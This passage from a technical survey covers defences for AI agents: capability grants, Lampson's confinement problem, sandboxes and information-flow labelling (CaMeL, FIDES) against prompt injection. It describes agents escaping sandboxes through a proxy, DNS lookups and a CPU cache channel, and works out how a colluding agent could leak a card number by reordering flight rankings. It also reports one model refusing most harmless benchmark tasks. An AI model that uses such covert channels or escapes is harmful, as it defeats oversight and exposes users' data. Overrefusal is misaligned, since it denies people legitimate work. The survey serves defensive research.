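| PORTICO | A monitor that follows a written task contract | The same monitor | A trusted event, such as passing tests |
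| DelegateGuard | A trusted adapter that reads the user's task | A monitor outside the model | Revocation of the grant or of any grant above it |

In all six, the language model can request an action but cannot approve it.

#### Checking a program before it runs

TACIT records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. If a program opens a folder for one block of code and tries to return a function that would read from the folder later, the compiler rejects the program because the function's type includes a capability that doesn't exist outside the block.

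Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with ten injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract secrets, for 131 trials per model. With the protection on, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret. With it off, Sonnet kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax in 91.6%. Sonnet failed in only two trials, both requests from the user, so the experiment shows a large benefit only for MiniMax, which revealed secrets in response to eight of the 11 malicious requests.

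The agents lost little performance by writing typed programs. In simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. MiniMax resolved 41.7% of a set of real software bugs with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

This method works only for code that the platform compiles itself, so it does not cover a booking agent on the vendor's servers. The type checks also do not cover outside commands that the program starts, so a sandbox has to restrict those. Odersky and colleagues expect that the compiler can limit a sub-agent to a subset of its parent's capabilities, but they have not yet evaluated this.

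#### Checking each call

AgentCap works with any agent whose tool calls pass through the platform. Its sample rule for sending money resembles the payment object. The token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must have checked the balance first, and the recipient must be supported by a trusted source, such as the user's request. An agent can delegate a token within the same session, but the copy keeps the same action and resource, and its budget and lifetime can't exceed the original's. Each delegation reduces the number of further delegations allowed, so a chain can't continue indefinitely.

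Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases). The table shows the results with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
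| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

In tests without attacks, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers ran each condition only once. They wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own tool and task descriptions and froze them before the tests, but a company would rarely know its agents' tasks so well in advance.

AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each denied or abnormal action. With the default settings, an agent loses write access after two such actions and all access after three. This would stop a malicious booking agent that keeps probing for gaps, but it could also shut down an honest agent that reads three poisoned hotel pages. An attacker might exploit this to disable a competitor's agent.

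IntentCap controls which source can supply each part of a request. The user's request supplies the goal, the approved destinations and the approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, a tool's description supplies the format of the call, and documents and tool results supply observed values. No source can fill another's fields, so a hotel page could provide a room price but not the account to pay.

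Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have rejected. When they merged all four sources into one trusted category, IntentCap wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94%. This is good evidence that keeping the sources separate matters. But replayed events do not react to the defence, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested IntentCap against complete attacks on a running agent or attackers who adapt to the labelling.

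Agent libOS deals with agents that change after approval by loading skills, writing tools or starting other agents. New tools may appear in the model's tool list, but they do not add access to existing resources. Each operation needs a live process, a matching capability, enough remaining budget and approval by a policy or a person. It must also stay within any ceiling the host has set for the task. A new process started from an old saved copy of an agent does not regain access that the platform has since revoked.

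In 33 scripted tasks, the runtime carried out all 119 permitted effects and no unauthorized ones. Zhang also ran real models on 12 main workflows, all of which finished safely and correctly. Another 30 runs compared two ways of showing tools to the model, and 26 of them were correct in every respect. Zhang designed the test tasks along with the system, so the results mainly confirm that the software follows its own rules.

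#### Ending access on time

Access that is appropriate during one step of a task may not be appropriate afterwards. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file to finish one step. PORTICO grants access to the file on request, if the task contract allows it, and withdraws the access when a trusted event marks the end of the step. A test that the monitor ran itself counts as a trusted event, but the agent's own statement that it has finished does not. In the trip example, the platform would close the payment object when the airline confirms the ticket, whatever the booking agent reports.

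In ten runs where an agent tried to reuse access after a step ended, PORTICO refused every time, while the same system with revocation switched off allowed all ten. In six scripted attempts to write through an old grant, PORTICO allowed none and the version without revocation allowed all six. These differences follow almost directly from the design, so the results on task completion are more useful. With the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, agents under PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs that needed extra access, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted resources. In another 42 runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 under the version without revocation. Some contracts closed access too early, and some agents did not ask for it again.

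DelegateGuard extends revocation to every agent further down the chain. If the user cancels the trip, the assistant's grant ends, so a sub-agent that resumes later no longer has a valid grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a fixed list of allowed destinations in ten cases. In five, a worker acted after cancellation, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

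### Tool menus are not permission

The word "capability" can mislead, because Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability gating" for the common practice of choosing which tools an agent sees, which has little to do with object capabilities. A tool that can pay anyone any amount still gives the agent ambient authority, even if it is the agent's only tool.

The paper examines the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three restrict which tools or actions are available. By default, none checks whether the values in a call are permitted before running it, though developers can add such a check. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain's default path accepted a well-formed call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker.

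ScopeGate, the paper's remedy, checks each call against rules that an operator wrote in advance. The tool must be on the operator's list, restricted arguments must have approved values, and amounts must fall within a range. Calls with side effects may also need an identifier that prevents repeats. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around the rules. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could revise its attack over 40 rounds. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic limits these results to the tested attacks and attack budget, and 40 rounds is a small budget for a hostile guest.

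A defender of object capabilities could argue that the failure comes from handing out the wrong object. The payment object needs no rule about payees because its caller cannot choose the payee. ScopeGate gets a similar result by checking the payee on every call, which suits existing tools better. Both approaches must still limit anything the caller can choose, such as the amount.

### What references leave open

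Like other permission limits, the payment object cannot stop an agent that earns commissions from choosing a more expensive flight within the $1,200 limit. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a related limit for data: a monitor that does not inspect message content must treat harmless and secret messages alike if they use the same permitted route. They propose combining capabilities with content checks. For payments, the platform can narrow the object so that it pays only for the fare the employee selected. But if that fare sells out, the agent cannot switch to another flight until somebody approves a new object.

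Language models also bring back part of the confusion that capabilities were meant to remove. In Hardy's case, the user would hand the compiler the right reference, but an assistant reads prose and chooses among the references it holds. If it has one payment object for the airline and another for the hotel, a poisoned message may lead it to use the hotel's object for a deposit the employee never wanted. TACIT has this problem too, since an untrusted model writes the program and picks the variables. Each object still limits the damage it can do, and closing unused objects leaves fewer for the model to misuse.

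AgentCap and IntentCap address the problem by restricting where sensitive values may come from, but they depend on labels. With GPT-4o, some attacks that got through AgentCap used arguments that the policy did not protect or fields that nobody had labelled. Such rules can also block legitimate requests. If the employee asks the assistant to pay the deposit requested in the hotel's email, the account number may appear only in that email. The platform then has to reject the payment, trust the email or ask someone to confirm the account.

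The hardest part is deciding what access to grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues changed the access their monitor enforced but not the monitor itself. With minimal access, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside web address for convenience, 30 succeeded. Other errors, such as leaving out the right to send anything, blocked all the legitimate tasks. Software can catch some mistakes, but it cannot determine whether the company should trust a given address. AgentCap's policy checker, for example, found that two contradictory conditions in one set of rules made it impossible ever to delete a customer record.

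Researchers disagree about whether a model should be allowed to help write the rules. Mellafe Zuvic rules it out at every stage, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. Zheng and colleagues let a model propose access, but their fixed checker accepts only proposals that narrow what the user has authorized. This avoids the problem as long as the user's choices are in a form that software can read, such as a selected file or a named destination. It may still make the agent less useful. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates its own policies, and found that GPT-4o completed 68.0% of AgentDojo tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap's handwritten policies.

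The employee's request for a trip to Singapore gives a city and dates but no airline, which is not enough information for the payment object. The payment desk has to wait until the employee selects a fare. It should then take the payee from the company's own list of airlines, because copying the payee from the booking agent's reply would let the guest define its own grant.

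## Can a guest be stopped from leaking what it has been shown?

The payment object lets the booking agent buy a ticket without access to the company account. But the agent still has to read the traveller's name, dates and passport number, and it still has them after the platform revokes its references. The company wants the agent to use this information for the booking and pass it to nobody else.

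Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes the same situation on the shared computers of the time. A customer runs a service, meaning a program that somebody else wrote, on confidential data. The customer can tell from wrong results that the service did its job badly, but will usually see no sign if it sends the data to the service's owner. Lampson calls preventing this the confinement problem. A solution must ensure that no confined program can pass information to anyone except its caller, even if some programs stop working as a result.

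### Lampson's channels and rules

Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three classes:

- Storage channels: the service saves the data where its owner can get it later, for example in a file or in its own memory. Even a service that only reads files can use this method if the system locks a file while someone has it open. The service opens and closes the file, and the owner's program tests whether it is locked, reading one bit each time.
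- Legitimate channels: the service hides data in something its owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. A strict format for bills can reduce this to a few bits or tens of bits.
- Covert channels: the service uses something that was never meant to carry messages. For example, it can vary how hard it works the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Other activity on the machine makes the signal noisy, which lowers the rate but does not stop the message.

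Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. It would also be safe if it never called another program, but that is impractical because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. He therefore proposes transitivity, the rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well.

For the other two classes, he proposes masking, in which the caller determines everything the program puts into them. The customer therefore determines its own bill, which Lampson compares to a purchase order. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can turn down the job. For covert channels, the operating system also has to enforce the caller's choice, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Since this can use a lot of computing resources, Lampson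 suggests limiting how much a channel can carry instead, if the customer can accept some leakage.

These rules apply to the booking agent with little change. The platform can start a fresh copy for each trip, but must then supply the traveller's seating preferences every time. If the vendor charges by the token, the agent can change the bill by writing more or less, so a flat fee per trip is safer.

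### What each type of sandbox blocks

Sandboxes mostly deal with storage channels and direct connections. The kernel, the core of the operating system, matters in several of these designs because a guest that takes over the host's kernel controls the machine.

| Sandbox | How it confines the guest | What the guest has to break |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel limits the guest's system calls and the files it can open | The host's kernel, or a gap in the rules |
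| Container | The guest also gets its own view of files, network and running programs | The host's kernel, which all containers share |
| Small virtual machine | The guest runs on its own kernel and on simulated hardware | The monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine |
| WebAssembly | The guest's code can reach only its own block of memory and the functions the host supplies | The runtime that executes the code |

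A restricted process is the lightest option. *Sandlock* (2026), a design of this kind, aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, because containers and virtual machines add too much overhead to a Python script that runs for only 50 milliseconds. Containers are convenient for running whole services, but Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, points out that a kernel bug in one container affects all of them. gVisor reduces this risk by handling the guest's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, though this makes the guest somewhat slower and limits compatibility.

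A guest running in a small virtual machine never interacts directly with the host's kernel. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in such machines, and so do E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two services that run agents. Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon uses, starts a machine in a few hundred milliseconds or less, so a platform can use a new one for every job.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly module can open a file or a connection only through functions that the host has given it, which are much like the references in the object-capability model. The runtime that enforces this limit can have bugs, so *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for financial agents, overstates the protection when it calls the result bulletproof.

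Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, report that agents have already escaped from containers and virtual machines through configuration mistakes and bugs. Their system puts the agent in one virtual machine and the software that enforces the rules in another, and the processor isolates each from the other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network or storage device of its own, so all its file and network requests go to the second machine, which checks and logs them. Even an agent that takes over its own kernel cannot change the rules, alter the log or read the credentials stored in the second machine. In a prototype on a development board, connections carried 51 to 70% less data per second than in a single machine. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

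### The permitted exit

Few agents can work without any connection, and by transitivity, whatever the platform lets them contact must also be confined or be secure enough to trust. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* how agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems escaped in the spring of 2026. The agents were allowed to connect only to a proxy server, from which they could download software packages. They found a chain of previously unknown flaws in the proxy and reached the internet. They also used the proxy as a shared message board to divide up the work. The sandbox rules allowed the agents to call the proxy, even though it was neither confined nor secure enough to trust.

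Tracekit Box restricts network access further by giving each job a virtual machine without a network card. Every outside connection passes through a program on the host that checks the destination against a list. If it isn't listed, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The virtual machine also cannot look up domain names, because another OpenAI agent had reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in such lookups.

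Ghosh notes that the system decides whom an agent may contact but not what it tells them, and that it cannot read the content of most encrypted connections. A permitted server may also pass data on by fetching things from other servers on request. If a sandboxed booking agent calls a model on its vendor's servers, Lampson's rule means the company must either trust the vendor with the prompts or require the agent to use a model inside the sandbox.

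### IsolateGPT

On a platform with many guests, another route for leaks is from one guest to the next. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, built an assistant that runs each third-party app separately. A trusted hub receives the user's requests. Every app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own memory and its own instance of a language model. When a user asks to email a file from a cloud drive, the system works as follows:

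1. A language model in the hub plans the task and picks the email app.
2. The hub's operator, which is ordinary code, starts the email app and gives it the data that the user agrees to share.
3. The email app asks the hub for a way to fetch files. The hub replies with the required format but does not name the app that will do it.
4. The email app fills in the request. The hub passes it to the drive app if the user consents.
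5. The file returns by the same route, again with the user's consent.

The hub also compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran. If an app makes an unexpected request, the hub adds a warning to the permission dialog. Users can grant some permissions permanently, but not those for irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to control each other or steal data. The attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time in a comparison system that loaded every app into one shared context. In IsolateGPT, an attack can succeed only if the user grants permission. A permission dialog appeared in 7.6% of the attacks, always with a warning. The researchers assumed that users refuse when they see a warning, so the test does not measure how many attacks would succeed with real people.

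In another test, a user told a medical app about heart surgery and asthma, then later asked a travel app to book a flight. The shared system sent the medical details to the travel app without being attacked. IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing the data. When the user refused, the travel app didn't get the user's name and email address either, so it couldn't book the flight until the user typed them in.

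Both systems gave equally correct answers on tasks that used apps. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the queries, but the delay grew with the number of apps. Tasks with one app took 39 seconds on average instead of 32, while those with 10 to 13 apps took 127 instead of 58. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. The timing tests granted all permissions automatically, so they leave out the time a person would need to decide. They also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably be faster in both systems.

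IsolateGPT lets each app connect to its developer's own domain if the user allows it, so it does not solve Lampson's problem. The design would keep a malicious booking agent away from the medical app's data, but the agent could still send its vendor everything it had received for the trip.

### Secrets the guest can use but not read

A platform can often let a guest use passwords and access keys without reading them, so the guest cannot leak them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) places a broker, a small trusted program, between the agent and the services it uses. The agent asks for permission to make one kind of request, such as sending a form to a given page on a given server. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session. The agent then submits the content, and the broker checks the destination, size and format, adds the key and sends the request.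 The broker removes sensitive data from the reply before the agent sees it. It also runs commands on remote machines itself, after checking that it has reached the right machine.

Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal against two systems that gave the agent its keys directly. When a prompt asked for the key to a web service, both revealed it every time, while CapSeal never did because its agent had no key to reveal. In the other security tests, no system leaked a key for remote machines or allowed a credential to be used outside its permitted scope, so these tests do not show whether CapSeal's extra limits help. CapSeal's mediation added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command. CapSeal does not protect against someone who controls the computer it runs on.

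Tracekit Box uses a placeholder instead of a handle. The agent writes the placeholder where the key belongs, and the host replaces it with the real key, but only in one field of requests to approved servers.

A platform could extend this method to the passport number. The booking agent would submit a form with a placeholder, and the broker would fill in the number before the form reaches the airline. The broker would also have to check the airline's confirmation for the number. This works for data that the agent only has to pass along, but not for the dates and destination, which it needs to choose a flight.

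### Eight flights and a card number

Suppose the company did not take this precaution, and the booking agent has seen the company's credit card number. The agent runs in a virtual machine with no outside connection. The platform gives it eight flights, and it returns them in order of preference. The assistant then shows the list to an expenses agent from the same developer, which does have an outside connection.

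Eight flights can be arranged in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 orders. If the two agents have agreed on a numbering of these orders, one ranking can stand for any number from 0 to 40,319. Each ranking can therefore encode any four digits of the card number, and four replies can carry all 16.

The same calculation in bits makes it easier to compare other kinds of output. If a guest can choose among *N* different replies, then *k* replies carry at most

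*k* × log₂ *N* bits

One ranking carries log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits. A 16-digit number needs 16 × log₂ 10, or about 53 bits, so leaking it takes four rankings, which carry 61.2 bits. Three carry only 45.9. If the accomplice already knows the first six digits, which identify the bank, the remaining ten need only 33.2 bits, and three rankings are enough.

An employee might notice if the worst flight came first. A more careful agent could rank the flights honestly and swap only neighbours that are about equally good, so nobody checking the rankings would find an obvious mistake. With four such pairs, it would have 16 possible orders, or 4 bits per reply, and would need 14 replies.

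The platform can reduce the rate by accepting less from the guest.

| What the guest returns | Possible replies | Bits per reply | Replies needed for the card number | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight flights, ranked | 40,320 | 15.3 | 4 | Nothing |
| The best three, ranked | 336 | 8.4 | 7 | Advice on the other five |
| The best three, sorted by the platform | 56 | 5.8 | 10 | Also the order of the three |
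| One flight | 8 | 3 | 18 | Any alternatives |
| Whether any flight is suitable | 2 | 1 | 54 | The recommendation itself |
| All eight flights, sorted by the platform | 1 | 0 | No number is enough | All of the guest's advice |

In the last row, the platform sorts the flights by a fixed rule, such as price and then departure time, so the expenses agent sees the same list whatever the card number is. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined this property in 1982 and called it noninterference. With a fixed rule, the company loses the agent's judgement, which may be why it hired the agent. If the vendor publishes its ranking formula, the platform can calculate the order itself, as Lampson's customer calculates the bill.

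A fixed order helps only if the guest does not also choose which flights appear. If it picks eight flights out of 20, there are 125,970 possible selections, so its choice can carry 16.9 bits. That is more than the ranking carried, and the platform's sorting does not remove it. If the guest controls both the selection and the order, it can send 32.2 bits per reply, and two replies are enough to leak the card number.

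Limiting queries reduces the total leaked. An agent that returns two full rankings per trip can send 30.6 bits, or about nine digits of the card number, while two replies of one flight each carry only 6 bits, less than two digits. But an employee who dislikes both flights must then search without the agent. The platform also has to count replies for as long as the card number stays the same, since nine trips at 6 bits each would reveal all of it. Using a fresh copy of the agent for each trip doesn't help, because the agent can use the travel date to decide which digits to send. A new card number for each trip would make the earlier pieces useless.

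Low rates protect long secrets much better than short ones. If the secret is whether the company plans to buy a firm in Singapore, a single bit reveals it, so even the yes-or-no reply in the table is enough to leak it.

The platform must also stop the guest from varying its reply in other ways. If the accomplice can tell a quick answer from a slow one, the delay adds another bit each time, so the platform should release replies on a fixed schedule. It should also remove any written comments on the flights before the accomplice sees the list, because cooperating guests can hide messages in ordinary text. It would be simpler not to show the expenses agent the list at all, and labels that record which data went into a reply can help the platform enforce this. The expenses agent may still learn from the receipt which flight the employee took, which would give it up to 3 bits per trip.

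### Guests on the same machine

Restricting the replies does not close covert channels in the hardware. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, some of the agents in separate virtual machines, with no network link or shared files, sent messages through their effects on the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both machines used.

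This is a modern version of Lampson's program that signals by slowing down the computer. Network monitoring would not detect it, because nothing crosses the network. Airlock removes some of the contact between the agent's machine and its host, but Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim that it eliminates timing channels or other effects of shared hardware. A platform can avoid many of these by giving a guest with sensitive data its own physical computer, or by running no other guest on the same computer at the same time. Either choice gives up some of the savings from sharing machines.

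### When confinement is practical

Confinement works best when the guest sees little secret data, returns a narrow reply and needs no outside connection. An agent that checks itineraries against the company's travel policy could meet all three conditions. The platform removes the traveller's name and passport number before the agent sees the itinerary. The agent replies either that the trip is allowed or that it breaks one of 20 rules, which gives 21 possible replies, or about 4.4 bits. A model inside the sandbox can do the checking, so the agent needs no outside connection.

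The booking agent meets fewer of them, but the company can divide the agent's job. The vendor's agent needs only the route, dates and budget to search for flights. Once the employee has chosen one, the platform's own software can add the name, passport number and payment. The vendor still learns that somebody at the company is going to Singapore that week.

Other work can't be divided like this. A guest that drafts replies from an employee's mailbox has to read a lot of private text, and it can hide a lot of data in the drafts. A sandbox can stop it from contacting its vendor directly, but the drafts go to people outside the company, and one of them may be the accomplice. If the guest runs on its vendor's servers, the company can't confine it at all and has to decide whether to trust the vendor with the mailbox.

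## How can an orchestrator use a guest's output without being steered by it?

Confinement controls where the booking agent can send the company's data. But the company also has to use the agent's reply, which may be mistaken, poisoned or written to manipulate the assistant. A safe design would use the reply to fill in values, such as a price or a departure time, but not to decide what the assistant does next.

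### Typed replies

The simplest design replaces the guest's prose reply with a form. The platform accepts an airline code from a fixed list, a flight number, a departure time and a price, and rejects everything else. An instruction to forward the employee's mail does not fit in any of these fields. If the form needs a free-text field, such as one for baggage rules, the platform can show the text to the employee without passing it to the assistant's model.

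Requiring structured output restricts only the format of a value, so an attacker can still influence the value itself. For example, a format check that accepts an airline's account number will also accept a thief's. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, ran 192 test cases in which an agent reads text that an attacker can write. Requiring structured output kept the agent from calling malicious tools, but in every case untrusted text still determined a field that it had no authority to set, and an unauthorized action went ahead.

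### One model plans, another reads

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. As Garby (2026) explains in *The LLMbda Calculus*, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads the data but can only return values.

Suppose the employee wants to send her manager a summary of the booking agent's offer. The planner tells ordinary software to fetch the offer, have the reader summarise it, and email the result. The planner refers to the offer and the summary by variable names and reads neither. An instruction hidden in the offer reaches only the reader, which has no tools.

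The reader can still return a false value. If the plan's next step is to pay whatever account the reader extracts, an attacker who controls the offer can choose who gets paid without changing the plan.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 with Google DeepMind, adds a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planner reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, before any model has read untrusted text. For the trip to Singapore, a simplified plan could look like this:

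```
trip  = calendar.find("Singapore conference")
reply = booking_agent.search(trip.dates, "Singapore", limit=1200)
fare  = reader.extract(reply, {price: number, account: text})
bank.pay(amount=fare.price, payee=fare.account)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, a short policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. The CaMeL literature calls these tags capabilities, although they only label data and do not grant permission.

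A plan can also contain branches, such as asking the employee when the price is above the limit. The reply can determine which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one.

### Two labels and how they combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the version behind Microsoft's system FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When a result depends on two pieces of data *x* and *y*, it gets the stricter label of each kind:

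integrity(*x*, *y*) = trusted if both are trusted, otherwise untrusted

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an email example in which restricting who can read a reply prevents a leak, even though no attacker is involved. Alex's agent reads a message from Priya about quarterly sales and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. A reply based on both messages may go only to people allowed to read both. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own.

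Two checks use these labels. The integrity check allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if its inputs are trusted. The secrecy check allows data to leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The secrecy check alone would not stop an injection from triggering an action, but it would limit what the action could reveal.

FIDES chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. It hides a tool result from the planner only if reading it would make the planner's context untrusted or more secret. The planner then gets a variable name instead, as in the two-model design. It can query the reader model about the variable or open the variable itself, but opening it restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

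### A payment that the check refuses

The employee asks the assistant to book a flight to the Singapore conference for at most $1,200. With the four-line plan, the booking goes as follows:

1. The planner writes the plan from the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has read nothing from the vendor.
2. The interpreter gets the dates from the calendar. The employee entered them herself, so it labels them trusted. The company has listed the booking vendor as a permitted reader of travel dates.
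3. The interpreter confirms that the vendor may read the dates and sends the search. It would refuse to send the passport number, which the vendor may not read yet.
4. The booking agent offers a flight for $1,140 and names an account to pay. The interpreter labels the reply untrusted and stores it out of the planner's reach.
5. The reader extracts the price and the account number. Both depend on the reply, so both are untrusted.
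6. The plan reaches the payment. The company's policy requires a trusted payee. The interpreter traces the account number back to the booking agent's reply and refuses the call.

The policy doesn't check whether the account is genuine, so it would refuse an honest vendor's account too, and no argument in the reply could change the result. To complete the booking, the planner must write a plan that takes the payee from a source the company trusts, such as its own list of airlines.

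CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, can reject the faulty plan before the assistant even contacts the vendor, because the program already shows where the account number will come from. One of its sample rules is stricter than the company's:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and a value is tainted if CaMeLoT cannot show that it is trusted. The rule forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount might come from an untrusted source. A program called a model checker looks for a run that breaks the rule, and the planner uses any such run to repair its plan. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies in this way. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file.

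### When a label may be lifted

Under the strict rule, the $1,140 price could never reach the payment either, so the company could not use the prices from the booking agent it hired. A person or a fixed rule has to be able to remove a label, as the employee does when she confirms the payment.

FIDES can also lift labels according to how many bits a value can carry. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted email, because the attacker controls only one bit. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks the inbox for a meeting request and creates a calendar event if it finds one. But counting bits is a poor guide when a single bit authorises something important, such as the answer to "has the manager approved this payment?"

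Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), ties each exception to one destination. Trusted code can check a file path found in an error log and release it for use as a file path, but that release doesn't allow the path to fill the approval field or determine which tool is used. Similarly, a company could release the booking agent's price for the amount field if the price is below the employee's limit.

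Microsoft's sample policy for keeping data confidential when an agent posts to a chat channel depends on what the agent has read. If its context is trusted, the agent may share the message beyond the data's current permitted readers, since no injection can have prompted the decision. If it has read untrusted text, every member of the channel must already be allowed to read the data, or a person must approve the post. The approval dialog can name the people who would be seeing the data for the first time.

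The platform should also itself label everything a guest returns, because a malicious guest that labeled its own results would mark its account number as trusted. Microsoft's prototypes let MCP servers label their own results, which is reasonable for a server that the company trusts.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings and a set of injection attacks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks and the number of attacks that succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

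| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, labels checked | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, labels checked | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack, but they cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised it to 50% by hiding untrusted values. When the researchers kept the values hidden but switched the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Costa and colleagues say that questions to the reader add delay and use more tokens, but they do not measure how much.

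CaMeL causes a similar drop in completed tasks. In 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it completed 49. In another 22, the plan ran but did not do what the user wanted. CaMeL's policies blocked most of the rest, although the test included no attacks.

### When one guest's reply becomes another's instructions

These designs protect one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a system can be vulnerable even when every agent runs CaMeL. A user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary, which carried the instruction, into a sentence for the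 notification agent. That agent's planner treated the sentence as its user's request and added the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool if agents can build requests to each other from earlier results. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner gets an instruction such as "send the provided content to the recipient" and only the names of the variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool result.

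They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks per model and setting, and measured task completion in separate runs without attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
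| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with either form of CaMeL. The researchers set no data policies, so adding a check like the one on the payee could have blocked more tasks.

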